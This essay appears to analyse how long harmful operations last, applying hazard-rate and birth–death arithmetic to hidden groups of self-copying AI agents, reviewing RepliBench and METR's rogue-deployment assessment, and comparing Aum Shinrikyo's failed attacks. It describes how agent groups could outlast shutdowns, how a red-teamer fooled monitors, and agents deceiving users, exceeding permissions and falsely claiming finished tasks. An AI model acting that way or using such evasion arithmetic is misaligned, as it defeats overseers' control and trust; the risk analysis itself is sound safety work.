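Pauses and repairs can prevent the next attempt, but they don't undo one that has already succeeded. Defenders' remaining options then depend on the harm. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, but a hidden group of agents stops when somebody switches off the computers it runs on.

### Three kinds of harm

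A *one-off event* does its damage and is over. The deletion of a database that has no backup is an example.

A *lock-in* is an event whose result lasts without further effort from the attacker. The main example in AI is a public leak of a model's weights, because strangers can copy them, run the model on their own computers and share it. AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, the developer no longer hosts it and can't patch its weaknesses.

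A *maintained state*, such as a hidden group of agents on someone's servers, ends when its upkeep fails.

| Kind of harm | Example | What the attacker needs | What defenders can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off event | Deleting a database that has no backup | One success | Prevent a repeat |
| Lock-in | Leaking a model's weights to the public | One success | Adapt to the result |
| Maintained state | Running hidden agents on a company's servers | One success, then continued upkeep | End it |

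A fast response helps much more against a harmful state that must be kept going than against a deletion or a leak. It can't reduce the loss from a deletion, and after a leak it can only give people more time to prepare. But a hidden group of agents may do damage every day it runs, so stopping it after one week instead of ten could prevent nine tenths of the harm.

Even a lock-in can matter less over time. AISI notes that the cost of developing a system with a given capability has historically fallen quickly. A leak therefore gives people early access to something that others would probably have built later, and it does the most harm when the leaked model is far more capable than anything else those people could run.

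AI companies have begun to separate these cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models that its own staff use, and describes catastrophic harm from both as "likely to be mitigated". The distinction affects which defences are useful. Reviewing an agent's actions the next day may be soon enough to end a harmful state that the agent must maintain, but only a safeguard that blocks the action can prevent a leak.

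One kind of harm can also lead to another. For example, a hidden group of agents might leak a file before anyone stops the group. If each day the group has a 1% chance of leaking the file and a 10% chance of being discovered, the leak comes first about 9% of the time, as in the race between success and detection.

### The chance of lasting a year

Suppose that an operation has a constant hazard rate h, which here means the chance that it ends on any given day if it has survived so far. To last T days it has to get through every one of them, so, as with pass^k:

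chance of surviving T days = (1 − h)^T

The operation's half-life is ln 2 / h days when h is small, just as an agent with a constant hazard rate has a half-life measured in task length.

An operation that is 99% reliable each day has a 2.6% chance of lasting a year (0.99^365). To have an even chance of lasting that long, it must be 99.81% reliable each day (0.5^(1/365)).

| Chance of surviving each day | One week | 30 days | One year | Half-life |
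|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | practically zero | practically zero | 1 day |
| 90% | 48% | 4% | practically zero | 7 days |
| 99% | 93% | 74% | 2.6% | 69 days |
| 99.81% | 99% | 94% | 50% | 1 year |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 69% | 1.9 years |

An agent that succeeds half the time may be good enough to delete a database, but an operation with a 50% chance of surviving each day will probably end within a week. This is the strongest reason to think unreliable agents can't keep a harm going.

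Skilled human intruders can survive for a long time. Their average stay in the BRICKSTORM cases was 393 days, which would correspond to a daily reliability of about 99.75% if the hazard rate were constant.

The average is misleading here too when some companies are more vigilant than others. If half of all companies find hidden agents at a rate of 2% a day and the other half never look, a hidden group has a 50% chance of lasting a year. The average rate of 1% a day would imply a chance of only 2.6%.

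### Mistakes and exposure

An operation's daily reliability depends on how many times its agents can retry a task, as well as on their success rate per attempt. Suppose an operation needs ten upkeep tasks a day and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one on a single try. If any failure ended the operation, it would have only a 35% chance of getting through a day. With up to three tries per task, that chance rises to 99%, but the operation has only a 2.6% chance of lasting a year. With up to five tries, its chance of lasting a year is 96%.

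Two more tries per task therefore raise the chance of survival from near zero to near one. As with the retried steps of a single task, this works only if the agent notices its failures, the failures are independent and a failed try does no damage. Restarting a crashed program may meet these conditions, but a failed try that makes a bank suspicious does not.

An agent's chance of an irreversible exposure therefore predicts its survival better than its overall error rate does. An agent that makes many private mistakes could outlast a more accurate one that makes a few in public.

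### Repair

Copies in more than one place help much more if they can repair each other. Suppose an operation runs at two sites, each with a 1% chance of failing on any day. Without repair, the chance that at least one site is still running after a year is only 5%.

If the surviving site can replace the other by the next day, the operation ends only when both fail on the same day. If the failures are independent, the chance of this on any given day is 1 in 10,000, so the operation has a 96% chance of lasting a year even though neither site has become more reliable.

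A few shared failures remove much of this gain. If one failure in ten disables both sites at once, the chance of lasting a year falls from 96% to about 67%.

### Copying

If agents can copy themselves, the group needs even less reliability from each one. Mathematicians model such a group as a birth–death process, in which each copy produces another at rate λ and is lost at rate μ, independently of the others.

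Let q be the chance that a group starting from one copy eventually dies out. Either the copy is lost before it multiplies, which has a chance of μ/(λ + μ), or it multiplies first, which has a chance of λ/(λ + μ). In the second case there are two copies, and the descendants of both have to die out, which has a chance of q². So:

q = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × q²

Multiplying through by λ + μ and factorising gives (q − 1) × (λq − μ) = 0, which has the solutions q = 1 and q = μ/λ. The smaller one is correct, because the chance of having died out by a given day starts at zero and can rise only as far as the smaller solution. A group of n copies dies out only if the descendants of all n do, so:

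chance of dying out = (μ/λ)^n if λ is greater than μ, and 100% otherwise

| Copies made per copy lost (λ/μ) | Start with 1 copy | Start with 10 copies | Start with 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.01 | 99% | 91% | 61% |
| 1.1 | 91% | 39% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 1.7% | practically zero |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% | practically zero |

If defenders remove 10% of the copies each day and each copy produces another at a rate of 11% a day, a single copy lasts only about ten days on average. Yet a group of 50 has a better than 99% chance of never dying out. A group of 10 has a 39% chance of dying out, usually because of bad luck early on. Keeping the group going no longer requires near-perfect reliability from any agent, only that copies appear slightly faster than they are removed.

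Making a copy also allows retries, because one success is enough. But each try may attract attention. Suppose each try succeeds with chance s, defenders notice it and remove the copy that made it with chance d, and copies are lost in no other way. The ratio λ/μ is then s/d, however often the copies try. If s is 5% and d is 10%, the group dies out. Trying more often only helps a group offset other losses, such as when owners routinely switch off the computers that copies run on.

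A group that is certain to die out can still do harm first. Suppose 50 copies are each lost at a rate of 10% a day and multiply at 9% a day, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of causing an irreversible harm. The group shrinks by about 1% a day on average, and the chance that the harm happens before the last copy disappears is about 37%. If the copies couldn't multiply, the chance would be about 5%.

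The formula lets a group grow without limit, which no real group can do. Computers cost money, and a larger group is easier to notice, so μ is likely to rise as the group grows. Any limit on the group's size makes extinction certain eventually, though this may take a very long time if the limit is high and λ is well above μ.

### A shutdown that reaches every copy

The chance of dying out falls so quickly with n because the model treats losses as independent. Real copies often share something, such as a cloud account, a supplier or a flaw that lets defenders recognise them all, so one action can remove the whole group.

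If a shutdown that stops every copy at once has a 1% chance of happening each day, the group's chance of lasting a year can't exceed 2.6%, however many copies it has. The group of 50 copies that was almost certain to survive when copies were lost separately now has a 97% chance of ending within the year.

OpenAI had launched all the agents that shared a message channel in July 2026, so it could in principle have stopped them with a shutdown of this kind.

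A shutdown that hits all the copies at once has to remove nearly all of them to end the group. If defenders remove 99% of a group of 1,000 and the remaining 10 still multiply 1.1 times as fast as defenders remove them, the group has a 61% chance of recovering. The true chance is probably lower, because defenders who have just carried out a large shutdown know what to look for and will remove copies faster. But they can't assume that a group they can no longer detect is gone.

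A leak of the weights also makes a shutdown less final, because anyone with the file can start another group. If defenders shut down each group after ten days and somebody started a new one 90 days later, a group would still be running a tenth of the time.

### Running a business

The same formula applies to an agent that must earn enough to cover its own costs. Suppose its savings grow by one day's costs on a good day and shrink by the same amount on a bad day. Its savings then rise and fall by one unit at a time, as the number of copies does, with the frequency of good days in place of λ and the frequency of bad days in place of μ.

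If 52.4% of an agent's days are good, it has 1.1 good days for each bad one. An agent that starts with ten days' savings then has a 39% chance of eventually running out of money, and one that starts with fifty days' savings has less than a 1% chance. If half its days or fewer are good, it will eventually run out. An agent can therefore survive many bad days as long as it makes a small profit on average and starts with enough money.

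Savings can't protect an agent from a single error that empties its account, just as they can't protect it from a common shutdown. In 2025, METR observed that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems were also making "catastrophic errors stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party". An agent's survival depends more on avoiding such errors than on its average score. An agent with a 1% chance each day of emptying its account has at most a 2.6% chance of lasting a year, however profitable its other days are.

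But a small shop is an imperfect test of a hidden operation. Nobody is trying to find the shop and close it, which makes it easier to keep going. An owner who sees the agent ordering the wrong stock can also correct it, which makes the agent's performance look better than it would be alone.

### METR's reasons for expecting reliability to matter

METR argued for a high reliability requirement in its November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One danger it considered was "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people, and evade attempts to shut them down. It judged this very unlikely for OpenAI models developed over the next six months if progress stayed on trend.

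The argument started from a deliberately high forecast of what those models could do by April 2026. Even on that forecast, METR expected agents to fail more than 20% of the time on day-long software tasks. It thought replication would require much more complex operations, which would have to withstand opponents such as the police and fraud investigators. It also expected agents to do worse in the real world than on its tests, as earlier agents had.

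An operation that had to complete a difficult day-long task every day, with an 80% chance of success each time, would have only a 21% chance of lasting a week. But most upkeep may be much easier than that. Paying a bill or restarting a program is a short task, and an agent can often try again if it fails. The argument about opponents is harder to answer, because an agent can't retry after an error that opponents notice.

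The forecast also had a limited life. It covered six months, assumed no sudden break in the trend, and concerned only OpenAI's models.

### Tests of replication

The most systematic tests come from AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 groups of tasks. They cover four abilities an agent would need to replicate itself without help: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computers, installing itself on new computers, and keeping its access to them while avoiding human control. The tests ran in a closed environment, with outside services simulated where possible.

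In the first round, the best of seven models had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. Models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as using a cloud provider's website. They completely failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, and struggled to set up robust deployments that would persist.

Pass@10 is a sensible measure for something an agent needs to do only once. If an agent must open an account and can try ten times, a pass@10 of 50% means it will succeed half the time. But for independent attempts at a single task, that score corresponds to a success rate of only 6.7% per attempt. If the task were essential and had to be done every day, the agent would complete it on only half of all days, even with ten tries a day. The same score can therefore indicate a real ability to start replicating but almost no ability to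 continue.

According to AISI, two models had reached a success rate of over 60% on 11 of the 20 groups by summer 2025, compared with less than 5% for the best model of early 2023. If replication took four consecutive steps, each with a 60% chance of success, an agent would complete all four 13% of the time and would need about 22 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. An agent could easily make 22 attempts if nobody noticed them, but AISI stresses that a real agent would have to complete the steps undetected.

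The models remained best at obtaining computers and money, and weaker at installing themselves on new computers and keeping their access. In the copying formula, they had trouble both making copies (a low λ) and keeping them (a high μ). A group with both weaknesses is likely to die out even if it gets started.

According to AISI, a model that can't do all of the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but one that can do them all might still fail to combine them. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a perfect score on the tests wouldn't show that a model would try to replicate unprompted. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of such spontaneous attempts.

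In the first round, models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, so their scores may have understated what they could do.

The tests also used models from 2025, before any model had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack, so they are weak evidence about agents from late 2026. Because they examine separate tasks, they measure whether an agent can build something meant to last, not how long it lasts. To show with 95% confidence that an operation's daily hazard rate is below 0.19%, the rate that gives an even chance of lasting a year, testers would need about 1,600 days of operation without a fatal failure. A hundred agents could complete those in 16 days, but the result would apply to a full year only if the hazard rate stayed the same after that.

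### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

Agents that work inside an AI company already have some of what a model must obtain for itself in RepliBench, including computers to run on and, in some cases, access to sensitive systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, released in May 2026, assessed whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared private information on how their staff used and monitored AI.

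The assessment covered the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents of February and March plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that, without this robustness, the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. In the arithmetic above, an investigation raises μ for every copy, and a high-priority shutdown is a common cause that can end all of them.

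The conclusion is more reassuring about harmful states that must be kept going than about single harmful events. It implies that a company would find a rogue deployment if it looked hard, but someone has to start looking, and Anthropic's earliest breach of 2026 went unnoticed for at least six months. Even a small, fragile deployment might need only an hour to leak or delete something.

The agents' strengths and weaknesses fit this reading. METR found that they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. One likely reason is that an agent trying to stay hidden gets almost no feedback on whether it is succeeding. If nothing happens, it can't tell whether it has gone unnoticed or investigators are quietly watching.

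How well monitors worked depended heavily on what they could see. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model and trying to get past the company's monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitors could read their equivalent of those notes.

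This protection would weaken if models learned to do hard tasks without readable reasoning, or if their reasoning misled the monitors, as it did when Anthropic later tested monitors on the Mythos 5 incident.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions, sometimes egregiously, to complete the task or appear to complete it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent that breaks rules to finish a task has little reason to keep a hidden operation going afterward. This makes a long-lasting rogue deployment less likely than the agents' abilities alone would suggest, but it doesn't make a harmful event during the task any less likely.

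### How far to trust the assessment

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have left the pilot without the public knowing, and they could redact private information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

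A reader who commented on the summary called these the structural limits of voluntary evaluation, because the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The criticism is fair, though readers can make it only because the organisation disclosed these choices. The organisation stands by its conclusions. Its finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is unflattering to all four companies, so it is unlikely to have softened its main result out of tact. It could more easily have been tactful in claiming that agents lacked the means for robust rogue deployments.

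Time is a more serious problem, because METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months". It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but its publications that autumn were narrower in scope. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case using only the company's own internal report. They call the review relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could veto its publication, though it made no redactions.

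In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a much larger amount of private data but concerned the danger of AI speeding up its own development. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

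Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of publicly available models were improving and becoming harder to measure. Neither November publication tests whether agents have become better at hiding or at surviving a shutdown, the abilities that the March assessment found lacking. The March agents were already plausibly able to start a small rogue deployment, so an improvement in those two abilities would matter more than further progress in writing software.

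## Aum Shinrikyo's repeated failed attempts

AI agents have been capable of serious harm for too short a time to show what happens when an attacker keeps failing for years, but the history of the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo does. The sect grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Between 1990 and 1995, its members repeatedly tried to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons, and none of those attacks is known to have killed anyone. But the sect killed 8 people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with chemical weapons.

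Much of the evidence about the biological programme comes from Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, whose team began interviewing senior members in a Tokyo prison in 2008. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on those interviews and was written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. Weapons proliferation specialist Philipp Bleek summarises its findings on the biological work in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He helped with the early stages of the study, so the two accounts are not independent.

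### Five years of attempts

Aum had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Estimates of its wealth go as high as $1.5 billion, a figure *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999) attributes to one of the group's leaders. In February 1990 Asahara and his followers stood for parliament and lost badly. Bleek thinks this humiliation turned a group that had expected to survive the apocalypse into one that meant to start it. By April the group had set up laboratories and begun its attacks, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

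In those first attacks, members released what they hoped was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice the attacks.

That autumn, police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraudulently buying land, not knowing that the group was building chemical weapons facilities on it. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

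The group resumed biological work in 1992, this time on anthrax. In June 1993, around the time of the crown prince's wedding, it tried botulinum again. A few weeks later it released anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, and then from trucks. Some birds and pets may have died, but nobody has found a human case of anthrax from these releases.

Meanwhile, other members were working on nerve agents, poisons that stop the body from controlling its muscles. *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, describes six chemical attacks among the crimes for which Asahara was convicted. On 9 May 1994, followers used the nerve agent sarin to poison a lawyer who represented Aum's victims, but he survived. On 27 June they released sarin in a residential area of Matsumoto where the judges in a lawsuit against the group lived, killing 8 people and injuring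 about 140. Between December 1994 and January 1995 they attacked three men with another nerve agent, VX, killing one.

In March 1995 the group made one more attempt with botulinum, at Kasumigaseki, a subway station that serves many government ministries. It failed, and on 20 March members released sarin on trains converging on the same station. The sarin killed 13 people and injured more than 5,800, by the ministry's count. Olson's earlier account gives 12 deaths and just under 3,800 injuries.

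### Why the counts differ

Published counts of Aum's biological attacks start at about four. Olson lists one in April 1990, two in June 1993 and one in March 1995. RANE's *Bioterrorism Sudden Death Overtime* (2007) counts seven large attacks between April 1990 and August 1993, four with anthrax and three with botulinum. Counting each target separately would give six for the spring of 1990 alone.

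The sources also disagree about why the March 1995 attempt failed. Olson says that a member chose not to load the devices, while CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies* attributes the failure to a faulty timer. If Olson is right, the group released nothing and arguably made no attempt.

Few of the biological attacks left independent evidence, so historians depend on what members said years later. Prosecutors limited the charges against Asahara to speed up his trial, and the 13 cases in which he was convicted include no biological attack. Writers have also copied each other's errors. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) calls the literature a case study in "the serial propagation of misinformation". Arms Control Wonk's *Death Cult Drones, Maybe* traced claims about the group and found that the number of sources behind them was much less impressive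 than it first looked.

The number of failed attempts affects what one can infer from them. If the attempts were independent, four failures would be consistent with a success rate as high as 53% per attempt, and seven with a rate as high as 35%. Neither count comes close to showing that success was impossible. What investigators learned about why the attempts failed is better evidence.

### Why trying again did not help

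Both biological weapons probably failed because the material was harmless. Bleek thinks the group most likely never obtained a dangerous form of either bacterium. Physical evidence supports this for anthrax. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues (2004), in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, analysed fluid that officials had collected near the building and found a strain that Japan uses to vaccinate animals and that doctors generally regard as harmless to healthy people.

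This is correlated failure in a severe form, because a harmless substance stays harmless however often someone releases it.

Aum Shinrikyo went ahead with its attacks despite several signs that its botulinum and anthrax were ineffective. Members tested the botulinum on mice and saw no effects. One member fell into a vat of the liquid, nearly drowned and never became ill. Others accidentally exposed themselves to the botulinum or breathed in the anthrax, and they did not become ill either.

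A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how informative these warnings were. Suppose the leaders were 80% confident that their material worked. Suppose also that, if it did work, each release had a 50% chance of making somebody noticeably ill, and an animal test or a serious accident had a 95% chance of revealing the effect.

| What the group observes | Confidence that the material works |
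|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% |
| One release that harms nobody | 67% |
| Three releases that harm nobody | 33% |
| Seven releases that harm nobody | 3% |
| One animal test with no effect | 17% |
| One animal test with no effect and one unharmed member | 1% |

Aum Shinrikyo could have learned more about whether its agent worked from one clean animal test than from four failed releases, because a release can also fail for other reasons, such as the weather. The group could have run such a test without outsiders knowing, but it acted as if it had no such option.

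One reason may be that bad news did not reach Asahara. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the launch of Danzig's study, says that senior members exaggerated the progress of their projects to win his favour. Danzig's team also found that the group's hierarchy gave power and resources to people poorly placed to judge the work. According to Bleek, Asahara eventually concluded from the failures that Americans had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons.

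Switching from botulinum to anthrax did not help either, although varying the attempts is the usual remedy for correlated failure. The same people worked on both weapons, and both weapons depended on bacteria. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, was a virologist with little experience of bacteria. Secrecy kept the work among a small circle of leaders, which made it hard to bring in the skills they lacked.

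A dangerous strain might not have been enough, because Bleek thinks the group would probably have failed at several later stages too. If a project has to get past four obstacles and has a 10% chance at each, its chance of success is 1 in 10,000. Removing one obstacle raises it to 1 in 1,000, and seven attempts at that rate would still have only a 0.7% chance of at least one success.

### What the switch to nerve agents changed

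The chemical programme gave the group a task its members could do. At the launch of the study, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, whereas a trained chemist can work from written instructions. The group had the same leader and was as secretive as before, so switching weapons improved its chances more than any number of further biological attempts would have.

All six chemical attacks on the ministry's list poisoned somebody, and three were fatal. These figures overstate the group's reliability, because a list of convictions is likely to leave out attempts that hurt nobody. Bleek reports that the group also tried to assassinate people with several other chemicals and VX, "consistently without success". That can't be right for VX, since the ministry records a death from it, but the account suggests there were other failures.

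The chemical attacks also gave clearer feedback than the biological ones. The attack on the lawyer in May 1994 failed to kill him but did poison him, so the group could tell that its sarin worked. The biological attacks had given no such sign. Takahashi and colleagues mention reports that the smell at Kameido gave some residents nausea and vomiting, but these are not typical symptoms of anthrax. The Matsumoto attack, seven weeks after the one on the lawyer, killed eight people, but the judges it targeted survived because the wind shifted, according to Fox News. Fox News also reports a rule of thumb from Danzig's study that chemists need weeks to make a weapon and biologists need months. A group working on chemicals can therefore learn from its failures several times as often.

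Even the chemical programme was erratic. Olson says the group's sarin plant had been out of use since an accident in the summer of 1994, and an attempt to recruit Russian experts that autumn failed. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* argues that, with perhaps a little more time or luck, the group could have killed tens of thousands of people. This is plausible for the chemical programme, whose plant was designed, according to Olson, to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but it is hard to believe of the biological programme, which had already had five years and still had the same people.

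### Cost, smells and police

Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018) estimates that Aum spent tens of millions of dollars on weapons of mass destruction. If $10 million of that went to the biological programme, its seven attacks would have cost about $1.4 million each. The cost of one such attack would pay for about 3,600 attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, at $400 each.

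The money did not run out, but the attempts did leave traces. Takahashi and colleagues reconstructed what happened at Kameido almost day by day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 June 1993 | Five residents report foul smells, and officials trace them to Aum's building |
| 30 June | Officials register 41 complaints and ask to inspect the building, but the group refuses |
| 1 July | Residents make 118 complaints, and officials collect fluid and refrigerate it |
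| 2 July | Asahara agrees to stop and to leave the building |
| 16 July | Officials inspect the building and find no equipment |
| November 1999 | The authorities agree to let a laboratory test the one remaining sample |

The neighbours therefore noticed the attack immediately, and their complaints ended it within days, but the group lost only a building. Officials had no reason to suspect a biological weapon, and the sample went untested for more than six years. Detection prevents eventual success only if it ends the whole series of attempts, which the neighbours' complaints did not do.

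An early test would have found anthrax bacteria outside a building whose occupants were already suspected of abducting their critics. Even a harmless strain would have been hard to explain, and the police would have had almost a year to act before the Matsumoto attack. This is clearer in hindsight, and the study concluded that a correct but partial picture at the time would probably have misled investigators (reprinted in Wittes 2011, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*).

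The same conclusions describe the police pursuit of Aum as "remarkably lax". Wittes also quotes the columnist David Ignatius, who wrote that police had evidence the group was making chemical weapons but could not prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas.

Arrests in 1990 stopped Aum's weapons work until 1992, a pause that took up at least a fifth of the time between its first attack and its last. The arrests were for a property crime, and the police did not know what they had interrupted. Danzig concluded that paranoia disrupts such programmes. A group that is hiding something serious may overreact to a minor investigation, so defenders can sometimes interrupt an attack they don't know about.

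In 1995, fear of the police hurried Aum's attack instead of delaying it. According to Olson, Aum had learned that raids on its buildings would begin on 20 March, and it attacked the subway that morning to kill as many policemen as possible. Pressure that delays an attacker who has no working weapon may hurry one who has, because a group that expects the police to shut it down within days gains nothing by waiting. Within 48 hours the police were raiding Aum's buildings throughout Japan, and in the following weeks they arrested more than 200 of its key members.

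### What the failures predict

Danzig believes that persistence is what matters. Fox News quotes the report as concluding that time allows trial and error, and that although this brought risk and disruption, "Aum found paths to WMD, and other terrorists are likely to do the same." He warned that such groups can look "almost laughable" when they fail. In publicising the study, CNAS (2011) compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, because most turn out to be harmless but a few do not.

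The revolver comparison suits Aum only if each chamber stands for a different method or a different group. A six-chamber revolver with one bullet, spun before every pull, has a 67% chance of firing within six pulls. Aum's biological programme was closer to repeatedly pulling the trigger of an empty gun. The group became dangerous when it turned to another method, and some persistent groups may never find one that works.

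William Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) draws a more reassuring conclusion from the biological failures. If a rich, motivated group with dedicated staff could not make a biological weapon, he argues, the task must be much harder than officials often claimed. He also thinks cults may be the groups least suited to it, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. According to Knowledge Should Be Free's notes on his article, also titled *Aum Shinrikyo’s Biological Weapons Program* (2021), the scientists ate poorly, lacked sleep and regularly used LSD. The leadership also interrupted the main project to pursue the Ebola virus and a laser weapon.

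Rosenau's two points are in tension, because the more the cult's own dysfunction caused the failure, the less the failure shows about how hard the task would be for a well-run group. Bleek recognises this problem and writes that Aum's difficulties had as much to do with bungling as with the weapons themselves, so a later group might do better. The chemical programme also suggests this. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* finds that fantastical thinking and capricious leadership hampered that programme too, yet it still produced a weapon that killed people.

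Danzig and Rosenau disagree less than they seem to. Danzig's team also called the biological programme a failure and judged chemical weapons more accessible to terrorists. Rosenau asks whether repeated attempts at one kind of weapon will succeed, while Danzig asks whether a group that keeps trying will find some way to kill. Aum's history supports Rosenau on the first question, since years of biological attempts failed, and Danzig on the second.

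Bleek warns that failed attacks may be a sign of more successful ones to come. He argues that the lack of consequences for Aum's earlier crimes emboldened the group, and he favours a firm response to smaller offences because he thinks it makes larger ones less likely.

A failed attack can be a useful warning even if the group that failed will probably never succeed. Suppose that 5% of groups that fail at such an attack later succeed, compared with 0.1% of comparable groups that have never tried. Groups that had failed would then be 50 times as likely to succeed later, although 95% of them never would. Nobody knows the true figures, because there have been so few cases. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. Still, testing a refrigerated sample costs so little that even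 a small chance of preventing a later attack would justify it.

### Applying the case to AI agents

Aum is a single, unusual case. Its history is well known because the group went on to succeed with another weapon, while groups that failed and gave up attract much less study. The case can show that persistence sometimes works, but not how often.

Aum also made far fewer attempts than an AI agent can. If each of its seven biological attacks had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success was only about 7%. Aum would therefore probably have failed every time whether success was impossible for the group or just very unlikely. The difference matters for someone who can make a thousand attempts with an AI agent, because a 1% chance per attempt would make at least one success almost certain. But the tasks an agent can easily repeat are mostly digital. A group that has to make and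 test something physical faces the same slow feedback as Aum did, even if software helps with the planning.

Some of Aum's weaknesses, such as lack of sleep, drug use and fear of its leader, don't apply to software. But agents can claim to have finished tasks they never did, just as Aum's members embellished their progress reports. An operator who believes these claims can keep repeating a useless method for as long as Asahara did.

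People can also refuse to take part. If Olson is right about the attempt in March 1995, one member stopped that attack by deciding not to load the devices, though the group carried out another within days. Aum's members had different consciences, so there was some chance that one would object. Copies of one AI model tend to respond alike, so if one copy accepts a request, most of the others probably will too.

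## Which success rate a time horizon should use when it measures risk

Aum Shinrikyo's seven failed biological attacks could not show whether its chance of success per attempt was zero or 1%, and tests of AI agents are no better at measuring such small chances. METR publishes its time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%, but for someone who needs one success in a hundred tries, the relevant tasks are those an agent completes 1% of the time. For a hidden operation that has to last a year, they are the tasks an agent completes almost every time.

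### From test results to a horizon

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the method in detail. METR has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and it runs an agent several times on each. Every attempt either passes or fails. METR then assumes that the agent's success rate, p, depends on the length of the task as follows:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

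Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. METR finds the h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. Each task from a large family counts for less, so that twenty similar tasks don't have twenty times the influence of one. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the whole calculation on random samples of the families, tasks and attempts.

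Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the 10% horizon is nine times the 50% horizon, and the 1% horizon is 99 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would then have horizons of 30 minutes at 80%, 18 hours at 10% and 198 hours at 1%. A smaller β spreads the horizons further apart.

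A horizon is therefore a point on a fitted curve, not the longest task the agent has completed. Kwa and colleagues, for example, gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, although it had succeeded at several tasks that take people more than four hours. The opening of Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* might suggest that a horizon is the longest completed task, but the text goes on to describe the curve.

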